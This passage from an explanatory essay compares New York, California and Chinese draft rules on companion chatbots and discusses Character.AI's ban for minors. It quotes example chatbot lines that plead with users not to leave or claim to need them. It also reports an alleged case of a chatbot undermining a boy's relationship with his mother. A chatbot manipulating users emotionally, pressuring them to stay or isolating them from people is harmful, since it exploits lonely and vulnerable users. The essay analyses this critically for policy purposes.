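Other changes involve people in the user's life. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that parental controls had been available since September 2025, and announces a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact. The user would choose this person in advance, as in a good safety plan.

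Character.AI made the most drastic change. In October 2025, facing lawsuits and pressure from regulators, it announced that it would limit users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then end their access to it by late November. The ban removed affection, commands and harmless storytelling at the same time, so teenagers' reactions cannot show which of these had kept them using the chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues consider the ban necessary but note that some users called it "absolute hell". Whether those teenagers slept better and saw more of their friends a few months later matters more than these reactions, but no published study appears to have asked them.

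### What the laws cover

Regulators acted against companion chatbots before any law dealt with them specifically. Boles reports that Italy's intervention led to Replika's 2023 update, and that Italy fined the app's owner €5 million in 2025. Newer laws cover companion chatbots specifically, but most of their requirements concern handling crises and telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

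New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Companies must also tell users that they are not talking to a human at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

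California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. Companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

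China's internet regulator published much broader draft measures in December 2025. They would forbid companies from aiming to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them addicted. They would also ban emotional manipulation and prohibit companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. The final measures were due to take effect in July 2026, and their wording may differ from the draft's.

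| | New York | California (SB 243) | China (December 2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claims of affection** | Not restricted | Not restricted | Not banned as such, but emotional manipulation is |
| **Pressure to stay** | Not restricted; reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human | Not restricted; break reminders for known minors | Companies may not obstruct leaving; reminder after two hours |
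| **Discouraging human contact** | Not addressed | Not addressed | Prohibits services that damage social relationships |
| **Crisis referral** | Required | Required | Requires a person to take over when a user expresses suicidal intent |
| **In force** | Yes | Yes | Final measures due to apply from July 2026 |

Neither American companion law would therefore prohibit a companion app from answering a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" or from telling a lonely man that his sister does not understand him. The Chinese draft's rule on leaving would probably cover the plea, and its rule on social relationships might cover the remark about the sister, depending on how officials interpreted the rule.

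The two American laws are also poorly suited to the pattern alleged in Raine v. OpenAI, because repeated helpline referrals would meet the requirement whatever the chatbot said about the boy's mother. A regulator can easily count referrals but would have to read the conversation to judge the advice about his mother.

New York's legal definition of a companion includes remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a personal dialogue. These behaviours determine which products the law covers, but the law does not restrict them. An earlier version of California's SB 243 would have gone further by requiring companies to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, which can keep people coming back, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

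Lawmakers have reasons to avoid banning affectionate language. Such a ban could be challenged under the First Amendment, and officials would have to decide whether "I'm glad you wrote" is affection or courtesy. A narrower rule would be easier to apply, such as a state law prohibiting chatbots from asking users to stay after they say goodbye. A regulator could test compliance by sending several hundred goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

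### The objection to cold replies

Many people object that making chatbots colder would most harm people who have nobody else to talk to. Freedenthal, for example, fears that suicidal users would feel rejected by a bare hotline number. Research on crisis lines gives this fear some support, since fewer callers hung up early when volunteers were accepting. Reactions to the loss of GPT-4o also give it some support. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning and described the old model as "like a friend of my heart".

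Switching models during an emotional conversation could have a similar effect. Someone who has just confided in a familiar chatbot may suddenly get a reply that sounds different, just when they are most likely to feel rejected. The new model may give safer advice, but that helps only if the user stays to read it.

The usual answer is that a chatbot can remain warm while giving up commands and claims of need. The man who has been alone all weekend could receive either of these replies:

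| Reply with a claim of need or a command | Warm reply without either |
|---|---|
| "I missed you this weekend, and I love our talks. Call your sister tonight." | "That sounds like a long, quiet weekend. Is there anyone you'd enjoy hearing from tonight?" |
| "Stay with me tonight, I get so lonely without you." | "I'm glad you wrote. Sleep well, and I hope tomorrow is easier." |

Several findings support this compromise. The San Francisco hospital letters were friendly and asked nothing of their recipients. In the experiments on goodbyes, needy pleas did little to keep people chatting, so companies may lose little by dropping them. One of the safest newer models tested on simulated users in distress was also less clinical than its closest rival.

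But the compromise would not remove every risk. Kirk and colleagues found in their trial that warmth can create attachment without any plea. A rule against directives would also need an exception for emergencies.

Some users would still be unhappy if a chatbot kept talking to them but stopped saying it loved them. After Replika's 2023 update removed the romance, many users grieved even though they could still talk to their companions. To someone whose chatbot has said it loves him for two years, polite concern may feel like the end of a relationship. This is a reason to treat existing users differently from new ones, who would not have heard the chatbot say such things.

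Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more when companies offered no practical help with a change, such as a way to save old conversations or continued access to the earlier model. The odds of lonely language were 49% higher after these changes than after changes with such help, although their statistical estimates suggest the gap would have closed in about ten days. They also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an immersive conversation with an AI reduced their sense of loss, especially if they were more attached. A company that wanted its companion chatbots to stop saying "I need you" could announce the change some weeks ahead and let people save their conversations and say goodbye.
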